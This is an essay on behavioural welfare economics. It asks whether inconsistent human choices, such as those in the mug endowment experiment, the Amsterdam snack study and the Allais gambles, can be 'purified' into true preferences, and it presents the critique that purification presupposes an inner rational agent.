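# Human error and the inner rational agent: whether irrational choices are departures from true preferences

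## Inconsistent choices and the question of which one is the mistake

Welfare economics judges whether people are better off under one policy or market arrangement than under another. Its usual standard is preference satisfaction, which means that a person is better off when she gets more of what she prefers. Economists mostly infer her preferences from her choices, so they don't have to decide for themselves what makes her life go well. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, gives two reasons for deferring to people's preferences. Some economists think that a person's own attitudes constitute her wellbeing. Others want to respect her autonomy whether or not she is a good judge of her interests.

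A ranking can do this job only if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, she also likes a at least as much as c. The ranking should also be stable from one day to the next and context-independent, meaning that it does not change with features of the situation that don't affect anything she cares about.

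Thoma illustrates the failures with someone looking for a flat. On the day of an annoying commute, she picks the small flat near her office. When the estate agent has hung pictures of nature on the wall, she picks the large one near the countryside. Her choice is context-dependent, though she would agree that neither the bad journey nor the pictures should matter. If the surroundings change what she gets, as a restaurant's decor can change a meal, they belong in the description of the option and the inconsistency disappears. Her preferences may also run in a circle. She may prefer a medium flat to a small one because it is bigger and closer to work, a large flat to the medium one because it is bigger still and closer to nature, and the small flat to the large one because it is closer to both work and nature. An economist then can't tell from her preferences which flat is best for her, because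 for each flat there is another she prefers.

Behavioural economists have repeatedly found failures of this sort in experiments on how people choose. A common response is to treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned correctly, and use those preferences to judge her welfare. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this procedure preference purification, a name they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and the preferences it produces purified preferences. The procedure requires the economist to tell which of two conflicting choices was the mistake. Infante and his co-authors criticise the procedure, and they open with three cases in which this is hard to do.

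### The price of a mug

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, studied how owning something affects the price people put on it. In one experiment, they randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University into three groups. They gave each seller a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices between $0 and $9.25. They asked buyers whether they would buy a mug at each of those prices. Choosers, who had no mug, indicated for each amount whether they would rather have a mug or the cash. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. In a repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia, the medians were $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

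At every price, sellers and choosers alike would go home with either a mug or that sum of money, so differences in wealth cannot explain the gap. Confusion and haggling habits seem unlikely to explain it either. In companion experiments, the same team had students trade tokens worth a fixed amount of cash under the same rules as mugs and pens. Trade in tokens reached 91% of the volume that standard theory predicts, while trade in mugs and pens reached 31% and did not rise systematically when the market was repeated several times.

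Each student gave only one valuation, so no individual contradicted herself. But the sellers were chosen at random, so a typical student would probably have named a much higher figure if the experimenters had told her that the mug was already hers. That hardly seems a good reason to value a mug at more than twice as much. Still, as Infante and colleagues point out, the result doesn't show whether $7.12 is irrationally high or $3.12 irrationally low. The shop price doesn't settle the question either. The mugs in one companion experiment sold for $6 at the Cornell bookstore, but someone with a full cupboard may sensibly value another mug at less than it costs.

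Kahneman and colleagues hypothesized that many such gaps, "far from being a mistake", reflect a real effect of a person's starting point on her preferences, because people give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Later evidence complicates that explanation. In surveys of 4,000 American adults, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found the same kind of gap for lotteries, but little sign that it was related to loss aversion in risky choices. They also found that people's selling prices and buying prices were at best weakly correlated. If owners simply added a mark-up to a settled value, those who demanded a lot to sell should also have offered a lot to buy. The weak correlation therefore makes it harder to argue that subtracting a bias would recover a true valuation, though findings about lotteries apply only loosely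 to mugs.

### A snack for next week

For *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) went to banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam and promised employees a free snack a week later. The menu included apples and bananas, which people in a pretest had ranked as the healthiest items, along with Mars bars, Snickers, crisps and nuts. One group of employees chose just after lunch and another late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. In each group, the researchers told some that the snack would come after lunch and others that it would come in the late afternoon. The analysis covers 200 people, 50 in each of the four combinations. The table gives the approximate share who asked for an unhealthy snack.

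| Time of choosing | For delivery after lunch | For delivery in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Late afternoon | 44% | 78% |

The differences along each row make sense because people expected to be hungrier in the late afternoon and ordered accordingly. The differences down each column are harder to explain. For the same delivery time, people who were hungry while choosing asked for more junk food, by 18 points in one column and 22 in the other. Everyone knew the snacks and how appetite changes over a working day, and being hungry this Tuesday is no reason to want something different next Tuesday.

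Hunger plausibly distorted the afternoon choosers' judgement about deliveries after lunch, since they were ordering for a time when they would be less hungry. For late-afternoon deliveries, however, the hungry choosers ordered in the same state in which they would eat the snack, while people who had just had lunch had to imagine an appetite they did not feel. The healthier orders from people who had just eaten are therefore suspect if the standard is accurate prediction but better if the standard is health, and the data do not show which standard to use.

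A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again without mentioning the earlier order. Among people who had ordered fruit, 82% of those who were now hungry switched to an unhealthy snack, as did between 62% and 69% of those who had just had lunch. At most 8% in any group switched in the opposite direction. Many people's preferences were therefore unstable over time.

Read and van Leeuwen explain the switch with a model in which people discount everything that is not immediate. Suppose that fruit is worth 25 units to a person when she eats it and 200 in the following period, that a chocolate bar is worth 100 in each, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. If she is choosing what to eat now, the fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so she takes the chocolate. If she is ordering for later, both periods lie in the future, so the fruit is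 worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100, and she orders the fruit. The model does not establish whether the extra weight on the present is a distortion, and the mistake could equally be in the advance order. The researchers interpret many of these employees as knowing what they would want later and being happy to demand restraint of their future selves but not of their present ones.

### Allais's gambles

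A mug's ownership and a passing appetite are obviously poor reasons for changing one's mind. The consistency principle at stake in the Allais paradox is less obvious. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the problem in the early 1950s as a challenge to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, on which a person values each outcome, weights it by its probability and chooses the gamble with the highest total. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book first published in 1954 that gave the theory one of its standard forms, discusses a version with four gambles. They can all be run as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

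| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

People choose between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4, normally seeing only the probabilities and not the tickets. Many take Gamble 1, because a chance at a huge fortune does not seem worth even a small risk of losing a large, certain one. Many of the same people take Gamble 4, because an 11% chance and a 10% chance feel nearly the same and Gamble 4's prize is five times as big.

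No expected utility maximiser can strictly prefer both. Write u for the value that a person puts on each prize, in millions of dollars. If she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0.5) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0).

If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10 u(2.5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5) + 0.89 u(0),

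and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5).

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers she assigns to the prizes. This is because, within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble she picks, and if she covers up that column of the lottery table, the two decisions are identical. Savage's sure-thing principle requires that outcomes common to both options not affect the choice between them.

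Someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 can become consistent by switching to 1 and 3 or to 2 and 4, and expected utility theory is equally compatible with both. Savage himself at first favoured 1 and 4, then gave up Gamble 4. He also accepted that a person who keeps both preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle, in which case neither choice was a mistake.

How many people choose this way depends a good deal on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 83 experiments from 30 articles. In a 1989 experiment with large imaginary prizes, 43.6% of 236 people showed the Allais pattern, 6.8% showed the opposite inconsistency and the rest were consistent. In a later laboratory study with small prizes, only 5% to 8% were inconsistent in either direction. Some designs reverse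 the usual pattern. Raising the stakes does not seem to make people more consistent. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, found that departures from the theory increased with the stakes.

Some of the inconsistency may be noise. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) examines a closely related effect, in which people switch to the riskier gamble once the experimenter scales down both chances of winning by the same factor. It argues that the usual test for this effect is biased against expected utility theory when choices are partly random. This could happen if people preferred the safer gamble in both decisions but slipped more often in the second, where the options look more alike. They would then produce the Allais pattern more often than its opposite, even though their underlying preferences were consistent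 with expected utility theory. If this explains a given person's choices, one of the two was a slip, but we can't tell which from the pair alone.

### An error with an objective measure

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, imagine a person who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If she has transitive purified preferences, at least one of these choices misrepresents them. To identify which one, an economist needs evidence that something went wrong when a particular preference was formed, and the cycle of choices does not provide it. Asking people what makes them happy does not solve the problem, because judgements of happiness also depend on context, as Infante and colleagues note. When people rate their satisfaction with life, they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time.

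Some mistakes are easier to identify. In certain retail energy markets, suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and a customer who picks a tariff that costs more for the amount she uses has made an error that hardly anyone would dispute. Wilson and Waddams Price (2010), in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, examined two sets of data on British electricity customers. Those who changed supplier purely to save money together gained less than half of the savings available to them, and at least 17% left themselves worse off. The effort of searching might explain why people miss the cheapest deal, but it cannot explain why some switch to a worse one.

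In this case, a single contract is enough to establish the mistake, without a second choice that conflicts with it. The tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of how the customer sees them, and the only assumption about her preferences is that she would rather pay less for the same electricity. There is no such price list for the mug, the snack and the gambles, so anyone who wants to call one of two conflicting choices the mistake needs another standard to judge them by.

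### Existence, discovery and permission

Arguments about such a standard tend to mix three questions. The first is whether purified preferences exist, meaning that there is a fact about what a person would prefer if she made no errors. The second is whether anyone can discover these preferences if they exist, and from what evidence. The third is whether someone who has discovered them may act on them, for instance by rearranging a canteen so that more people take the fruit.

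These questions can have different answers. Thoma argues that when a person's wants are vague, there may be no determinate purified preference, in which case even an observer with perfect methods could not find one. Hausman accepts purification as a way of measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudges, the changes in presentation that policymakers use to steer people's choices. The rest of this account is mainly about whether purified preferences exist and whether they can be discovered. Whether anyone may intervene is also a question for political philosophy, and settling what is good for a person would not by itself settle what others may do about it.

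## The view that mistakes are departures from what a person would choose if she reasoned well

One possible standard is what the same person would have chosen if she had reasoned well. The economist and utilitarian John Harsanyi set out this idea in a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He used the term "manifest preferences" for the preferences a person's behaviour shows, which may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or emotions that hinder rational choice. Her "true preferences" are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi argued that society should aim to satisfy people's true preferences.

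Harsanyi needed the distinction because he also held a principle he called preference autonomy, which says that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." This principle seems to leave no room for saying that a person wants something that is bad for her. Hedonist utilitarians can call a want irrational if its object won't bring pleasure, and utilitarians who follow G. E. Moore can do so if it won't produce a valuable state of mind, such as the enjoyment of art. Harsanyi rejected both tests because people often care about things other than their own states of mind. Someone who gives a friend a present, for example, mainly wants the friend to be pleased. He proposed instead that saying a person wants something bad for her means that what she is now trying to get conflicts with her own preferences at some deeper level.

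On this account there is a fact about what a person truly prefers, but Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information about it. His definition also does not specify, for instance, whether hunger or fullness is the best state of mind for ordering next week's snack. He excluded sadism, envy and malice from his measure of social welfare, even when they are true preferences, because goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another.

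### The cafeteria

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler brought a similar standard into public policy. They imagine the director of a cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make them best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. She can't follow the last policy, though it sounds the most respectful, because what customers choose depends on how she arranges the food. Since she has to put the food in some order, Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she may as well pick the one that does her customers the most good.

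Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, retell the story with an invented director of school catering, Carolyn, who finds that moving dishes around can raise or lower the consumption of many of them by as much as 25%. They advise her to steer the children towards healthier food while leaving every dish on offer. The aim of such a policy, they write, is to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Because people's choices change with the display, that judgement cannot simply be whatever they choose. Thaler and Sunstein therefore define bad decisions as those that people would not have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The 2003 article gives the same definition without the condition about attention.

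Sunstein and Thaler also write that if the arrangement of the food has a significant effect on what customers select, "then their true 'preferences' do not formally exist", which is hard to reconcile with this definition. A charitable reading is that the customers have no ready-made ranking of the dishes but would form one under the four ideal conditions. As Infante and colleagues point out, that ranking would have to stay the same however the director displayed the food, or she could not use it to choose a display. Sunstein and Thaler rely on this assumption without defending it.

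Sunstein (2024) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference and a nudge helps them act on it. In the second, people have a problem with self-control and would welcome help. He considers both groups large. In the third, people have no settled preference beforehand, or come to like whatever the nudge leads them to. For these cases, he suggests asking directly about their welfare, or looking at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

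Much of the view's appeal is that it seems to let policymakers help people without imposing aims on them. Sunstein and Thaler compare people who choose badly to a chess novice, who loses to an experienced player because he makes moves that a few hints would improve. The novice already wants to win, so the hints impose no aim on him. Infante and colleagues contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the sake of a balanced diet. The parent may be right, but the child wants the chocolate and really does enjoy it, so by any reason he can understand he is making no mistake. If adults' inconsistent choices are errors like the novice's, a policymaker can correct them without treating adults as children. But the comparison depends on how well we know people's aims, and while we know that the chess player wants to win, we don't know in advance how much a diner would want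 cake if she reasoned perfectly.

### When choices are poor evidence

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. They think the two often coincide. For example, a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla shows a preference that deserves respect. They are more doubtful about a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, because surveys find that workers on average rate such shares as less risky than a diversified fund.

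They list five conditions that should make an economist doubt that a choice reflects a person's true preferences. People may accept a default without really choosing, face a complicated decision, have little experience of the consequences, be influenced by marketing, or have to weigh the present against the future. Saving for a pension can involve all five. At four American companies that changed how employees joined the pension plan, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after being hired when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, participation was between 86% and 96%. Employees could join or leave under either system, so many of them must have accepted whatever their employer had set up.

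To find out what such people would prefer, Beshears and colleagues look for conditions in which errors are less likely. One approach is to remove the default and require a decision. When one firm did this, about 95% of new employees made a decision, and enrolment was between its levels under the two defaults, slightly closer to the level under automatic enrolment. In a lecture, Laibson (2010), one of the team, gives rough figures for a typical firm. Participation is 40% when people must sign up, 50% when they need only tick a box, 70% when they have to choose and 90% when the firm enrols them automatically. He asks which of these is the normative preference. There is a good case for the forced choice, but it removes only errors that come from the default. Someone who misunderstands investment risk will still misunderstand it when she has to decide.

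The choices people make after gaining experience are also evidence of what they prefer. New holders of credit cards pay four times as much in fees as people who have held a card for at least four years, and paying a fee makes a person a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Newcomers are probably learning to avoid a mistake, such as paying $30 for being late with a bill, rather than changing their preferences. Economists can also consult what people report about their own goals, what trained people choose, and what large groups choose on average. All of these measures can mislead. An average does so when most people err in the same direction, as they probably do with their employer's shares. Beshears and colleagues therefore want governments to give advice only when the different measures tend to agree, and to leave people free to ignore it.

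In their remaining method, structural estimation, the economist builds a model of how people actually choose, including their errors, and estimates its parameters from data. She also adopts rules for deciding which parameters represent a person's interests and which to discard. For instance, if she thinks that impatience is an error but caution about risk is not, she can estimate both and keep only the caution. She can use the data to measure impatience, but not to establish that it is an error.

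### Choice with frames

In the standard model of choice, an economist records the set of available options, A, and which of them the person picks. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, instead define a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where the frame f is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway. Examples of frames are the order of names on a ballot and which option an online shop has ticked in advance.

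In one of their examples, a person assigns each option x a value u(x) but gives the default option a bonus, β(x). She keeps the default if its u(x) + β(x) is at least as great as the value of every other option. The sellers in the mug experiment fit this model if the mug counts as their default, while the choosers had no default and so no bonus. The model fits the choices equally well whether the bonus is a bias or a real attachment to one's possessions. If it is a bias, the choosers' lower valuation is the purified one, but if it is a real attachment, the sellers' higher figure is what a mug was worth to a typical owner.

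The economist has more information in a second example. Suppose that a customer in a canteen notices crisps first, then chocolate, then fruit, but prefers fruit to chocolate and chocolate to crisps. She takes the crisps if she has time to consider only one item, the chocolate if she considers two, and the fruit if she considers all three. An observer who knows how many items she considered can recover both rankings by offering her pairs of items. Her choice when she considers only one item in a pair shows which she notices first, and her choice when she considers both shows which she prefers.

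If he does not know how many items the customer considered, he can infer that one item ranks above another only when it is ahead in both attention and preference. Salant and Rubinstein show that attention and preference play exactly the same role in the inferred ranking. In the canteen the two orders are opposites, so she takes each of the three items on some occasion, and he would learn nothing.

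The economist must first decide what counts as a frame. Salant and Rubinstein warn that some details only look like frames. To a matchmaker, for example, pairing the same man with a different woman is a different outcome. The decision seems easy in the canteen, because it is hard to see how overlooking the fruit could improve anyone's choice, but it is harder in the case of the mug. Salant and Rubinstein imagine a social planner who reorders a list so that people see the better options first, but they express reservations about equating what people choose with what is good for them. Bernheim and Rangel, who independently developed a similar framework, use it to judge welfare without looking for hidden preferences.

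### Beliefs inferred from bets

False beliefs about measurable events are easier to recognise as errors. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) assume very little about what a person wants, usually that she prefers more money to less and doesn't care which way a coin lands. This lets them infer her beliefs from her bets. Where her beliefs differ from the true probabilities, they look for a theory of the error that also explains her behaviour elsewhere. With that theory, they can infer her preferences from her choices.

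A shorter paper by Kőszegi and Rabin, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, gives a simple example. After three heads in a row, a person turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. With a fair coin, the bet she refused is better, since both offer the same chance of $120 and hers pays $5 less otherwise. After three tails she makes the same mistake in reverse, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. The obvious explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is due.

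The economist can now make sense of choices that would otherwise be baffling. After three heads, the same person prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. After three tails, she prefers four oranges on heads and four apples on tails to five apples on heads and five oranges on tails. In both cases she gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she must like oranges more than apples. If the economist insisted that her beliefs were correct, he would have to suppose that her taste in fruit depends on the coin tosses.

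In the longer paper's numerical example of the correction, Fiona and Giles both value each sum of money at its square root. Giles gives heads and tails a weight of 0.5 each, regardless of earlier tosses. After six heads in a row, Fiona gives heads 0.45 and tails 0.55. Replacing her weights with 0.5 makes her preferences identical to his. Preference purification is most convincing here because we know the right probabilities independently of what Fiona thinks, just as we know the price of electricity under each tariff.

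People can also be wrong about their own future behaviour. Köszegi and Rabin imagine asking someone to bet a small sum on whether she will later choose an appetiser or a full meal. She bets on the meal if she is hungry when asked and on the appetiser if she is full, but her eventual choice depends only on how hungry she is when she makes it. She underestimates how much her preferences will change with her appetite, an error psychologists call projection bias. Similarly, when researchers asked heroin addicts to price a future dose of a heroin substitute, those who were currently satisfied offered less than those who were craving, though all of them had years of experience.

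To recover preferences in such cases, Köszegi and Rabin assume that a hungry person understands what food is worth to her when she is hungry, and a full person understands what it is worth to her when she is full. Comparing the two also requires a good, such as retirement savings, whose value doesn't vary with appetite. Someone applying this assumption to the Amsterdam snack experiment would favour the orders that people made at the same time of day as the delivery, and treat the other two groups' orders as distorted. Health would matter only as far as the employees themselves cared about it.

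### Attributes that stand out

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, attribute the error to attention. They treat a product as a bundle of attributes, such as quality and price. In their model, a rational consumer gives each attribute a constant weight, while a real consumer gives extra weight to the most salient attribute, the one on which the product differs most from the average of the products on offer.

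Suppose a shop sells one wine for $20 and another for $10, and a customer values the quality of the first at $31 and of the second at $20. The more expensive wine gives her $11 more in quality for $10 more, so with constant weights she would buy it. But the difference in price is proportionally larger than the difference in quality, so price stands out. If she gives quality only half its proper weight, the extra quality counts for $5.50 against an extra cost of $10, and she buys the cheaper wine.

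A restaurant then offers the same wines at $60 and $50. The extra cost is still $10, but it is now a small share of either price, and quality stands out. If she gives price half its weight, she compares $11 of extra quality with $5 of extra cost and orders the more expensive bottle. According to the model, her purchase in the shop was the mistake.

With enough observations of a consumer who fits the model, an economist can recover the constant weights and use them as her purified preferences. The model assumes that these weights exist and that salience distorts a consumer's values but has no part in forming them. The second assumption seems reasonable when a customer would be embarrassed to notice the pattern in her choices. But someone might have no fixed rate at which she trades quality against money, and might work out what a better wine is worth only by comparing it with the others on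 the list. The economist would then attribute to her a preference she never had.

### Correcting a patient's answers

A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health, but her answers are inconsistent with expected utility theory. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, regard that theory as the right account of how to decide under risk. If the patient were awake, they would prefer to interview her and ask her to reconsider the inconsistencies. When that is impossible, they propose using a psychological model to estimate how her answers depart from the theory, and then removing the departures.

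The model is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. In this theory, people respond to a probability p as if it were a different number, w(p), called its decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman described the relation with the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Bleichrodt and colleagues set γ to 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains. The function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones, so an even chance receives a weight of about 0.42.

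Suppose the patient was indifferent between living 14 more years for certain and taking an even chance of 40 years or immediate death. Let u(t) be the value she puts on living t more years, with u(0) = 0 for immediate death. Taken at face value, her answer means u(14) = 0.5 u(40). But if she treated the 50% chance of 40 years as if it were 42%, then u(14) = 0.42 u(40). The correction attributes part of her reluctance to gamble to how she handles probabilities, instead of attributing all of it to how she values extra years.

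The difference can change which treatment the doctor chooses. If an operation offers the patient a 45% chance of 40 years and otherwise kills her, while medication offers 14 years for certain, medication is better on the uncorrected figures (0.5 against 0.45), but the operation is better on the corrected ones (0.45 against 0.42). The patient would have refused the operation if she had been awake, since she was only just willing to accept a 50% chance. A doctor who applies the correction therefore assumes that her refusal would have been a mistake.

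Doctors can also ask about the same preference by fixing the 14 years and asking what chance of 40 years would make the gamble just as good. Prospect theory predicts a different answer to this question, which is a reason not to take either answer at face value. With the 14 years given, she tends to treat them as already hers and to see death as a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than gains. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and use a slightly different weighting function for them. With these estimates, the same patient would demand a chance of about 70%. Without correction, her first answer implies that 14 years are worth half as much to her as 40, and her second implies that they are worth 70% as much. Once corrected, both answers give 42%.

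These figures describe a patient who fits the theory perfectly. Bleichrodt and colleagues also tested the correction on real answers, and it removed the discrepancies between the two kinds of question. This is good evidence that the correction removes an effect of how the questions are asked. It is weaker evidence about what an individual patient would want on reflection, because standard estimates describe typical behaviour and she may not be typical.

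The same weighting function accounts for the Allais choices. Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 lowers the chance of winning something from 100% to 99%, and w(1) − w(0.99) is about 0.088. Moving from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 lowers it from 11% to 10%, and w(0.11) − w(0.10) is about 0.009. A drop of one percentage point therefore counts for about ten times as much when it removes certainty.

The correction can also show which of the two choices was the mistake. Suppose that $500,000 is worth 0.8 to a particular person, on a scale where nothing is worth 0 and $2,500,000 is worth 1. In Gamble 2, the large prize gets a weight of w(0.10) and the smaller one gets w(0.99) − w(0.10). The table shows the value of each gamble with decision weights and with the true probabilities.

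| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With decision weights | 0.800 | 0.767 | 0.156 | 0.186 |
| With true probabilities | 0.800 | 0.812 | 0.088 | 0.100 |

Using decision weights, she picks Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do. She would pick 2 and 4 if she used the true probabilities, so taking Gamble 1 was the mistake. If $500,000 were worth 0.93 to her, she would still pick 1 and 4 using decision weights, but she would pick 1 and 3 using the true probabilities, so the mistake would be taking Gamble 4. The pair of choices alone therefore doesn't show which one was the mistake, but an economist with a separate estimate of how she values the prizes can work it out.

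The answer depends on accepting expected utility theory as the standard. Savage conceded that someone might keep both Allais preferences on reflection, but the formula does not allow for this. Critics of purification also deny that weighting probabilities in this way is an error of reasoning.

### Assumptions that choices cannot test

Köszegi and Rabin admit that their method needs assumptions that no choice could confirm, but they argue that ordinary welfare economics needs such assumptions too. Suppose that a person always picks cake when she can have either cake or a painful death. An economist would infer that cake is better for her, but her choices also fit the theory that she would be happiest if someone imposed death on her with no alternative, and that she dislikes death only when she could have had cake. Letting her choose whether to have cake as an option doesn't test this theory,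 because while she is making that choice she can still avoid death. Since her behaviour can't rule the theory out, we dismiss it only because it is absurd.

If all welfare economics rests on such assumptions, purification can't be faulted merely for relying on them too. The assumptions should be judged by how reasonable they are in each case. Hardly anyone would dispute that a preference for money doesn't depend on the last three flips of a coin. It is much more contentious to assume that an owner's attachment to a mug is a bias, or that each attribute of a wine has a fixed value to the buyer.

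We can be certain that someone made a mistake without knowing why she made it. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic and would commit herself to doing so, but who asks for anaesthetic when the time comes. Her prediction was wrong, but her behaviour fits two explanations that lead to opposite advice. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or she may have had a considered wish for a natural birth and lacked the self-control to carry it through, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

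Köszegi and Rabin reply that economists often face rival explanations and can test them by looking at what else each one predicts. For example, if the woman also underestimates other pains that she isn't currently feeling, a failure of imagination becomes a more likely explanation. Such evidence can show which psychological process produced a choice. It is less useful when people agree about the process but disagree about whether it is an error, as they do about the weighting of probabilities.

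## The objection that purification assumes an inner rational agent

Köszegi and Rabin argue that every welfare economist needs some assumptions that cannot be tested against people's choices. If so, critics of purification have to say which of its assumptions is unreasonable. Infante and colleagues object to the assumption that a person who made no errors of reasoning would have context-independent preferences. Earlier critics had complained that such preferences are difficult to discover, or that acting on them fails to respect people's autonomy. Infante and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no general reason to think such preferences exist.

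### Four properties

The economist who purifies preferences does not usually mention an inner agent, so the critics have to show where one comes in. In a reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, ascribe four properties to behavioural welfare economics:

1. Economists apply it to choices that depend on features of the situation with little or no apparent relevance to people's interests.
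2. Their standard of welfare is the satisfaction of purified preferences, which are those a person would reveal if limits of attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control led her into no errors.
3. Purified preferences express her own judgements about her interests. They need not follow anything objective, such as her wealth or health, or a passive experience such as happiness.
4. In the cases at issue, purified preferences are context-independent.

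The third property is the reason for purification, since an economist with an objective measure of wellbeing could apply it directly, without asking what people would choose under ideal conditions. But the third property also makes the fourth hard to justify. A customer's ranking of electricity tariffs can be coherent because it follows their prices, but if her ranking of cake and fruit is coherent, her own reasoning must have made it so. An economist who purifies preferences therefore has to assume that each person has an inner rational agent, meaning a capacity for reasoning that produces a coherent ranking whenever nothing interferes with it.

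The phrase "inner rational agent" suggests a second person inside the head. The critics arrived at it through an article on nudges by Hausman and Brynn Welch, who worry that a nudge which exploits flaws in someone's decision-making may circumvent her will. Infante and colleagues ask whose will this could be. The actual customer decides through the same psychological mechanisms that the nudge exploits, so the circumvented will seems to belong to someone whom those mechanisms do not govern. In the talk *Does behavioural public policy correct individuals' 'biases' and 'errors'?*, Sugden (2023) describes this agent as trapped in a psychological shell. When attention fails, information does not reach the agent, and when self-control fails, the agent's decisions are not carried out.

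In their reply to Hausman, however, Infante and colleagues write that they "mean no more than" the four properties when they refer to an inner rational agent. A purifier who denies believing in a literal agent inside the person must therefore still give up one of the properties or explain why error-free reasoning would produce context-independent preferences. The critics think she will fail for three reasons: purified preferences play no part in psychological explanations of choice, nobody has specified what correct reasoning is, and correct reasoning may leave some options unranked.

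### Psychology without a correct choice

To explain why shoppers choose differently when a shop rearranges its products, a psychologist needs to know how the display affects shoppers' attention and how attention affects the weight they give to each product attribute. According to Infante and colleagues, calling one distribution of attention correct and the rest errors adds nothing to this explanation.

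The wine buyer in Bordalo and colleagues' model gives quality half its proper weight in the shop and price half its proper weight in the restaurant, so quality counts four times as much relative to price in the restaurant as in the shop. An economist could just as well treat the shop weights as correct and say that she gives quality four times its proper weight relative to price in the restaurant, or treat the restaurant weights as correct and say that she gives it a quarter of its proper relative weight in the shop. Under either assumption, he would predict the same purchases as the original model does.

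Sugden gives an example from market regulation. Many people who buy a new car accept expensive insurance for it at the point of sale, though they would turn down a cheaper policy later. One could say that the salesroom leads them to give insurance too much attention, or that they give it too little once they have driven home. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the purchase is a mistake under the first, and the later refusal is a mistake under the second.

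These examples don't show that it is wrong to speak of errors at all. A psychologist can explain why a child writes that 7 × 8 is 54 without mentioning that the answer is 56, and the child has still made a mistake. But multiplication has rules that anyone can state and that don't depend on how the child thinks. The first criticism is therefore much stronger when combined with the second, that purifiers have listed the ways reasoning can go wrong without describing correct reasoning.

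Daniel Kahneman made a related complaint in 1996 that the economist Charles Plott's theory assumed a latent rationality that people's behaviour did not show. Kahneman argued that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. Infante and colleagues apply this argument to purification, which treats psychology as interfering with rational choice but never producing it.

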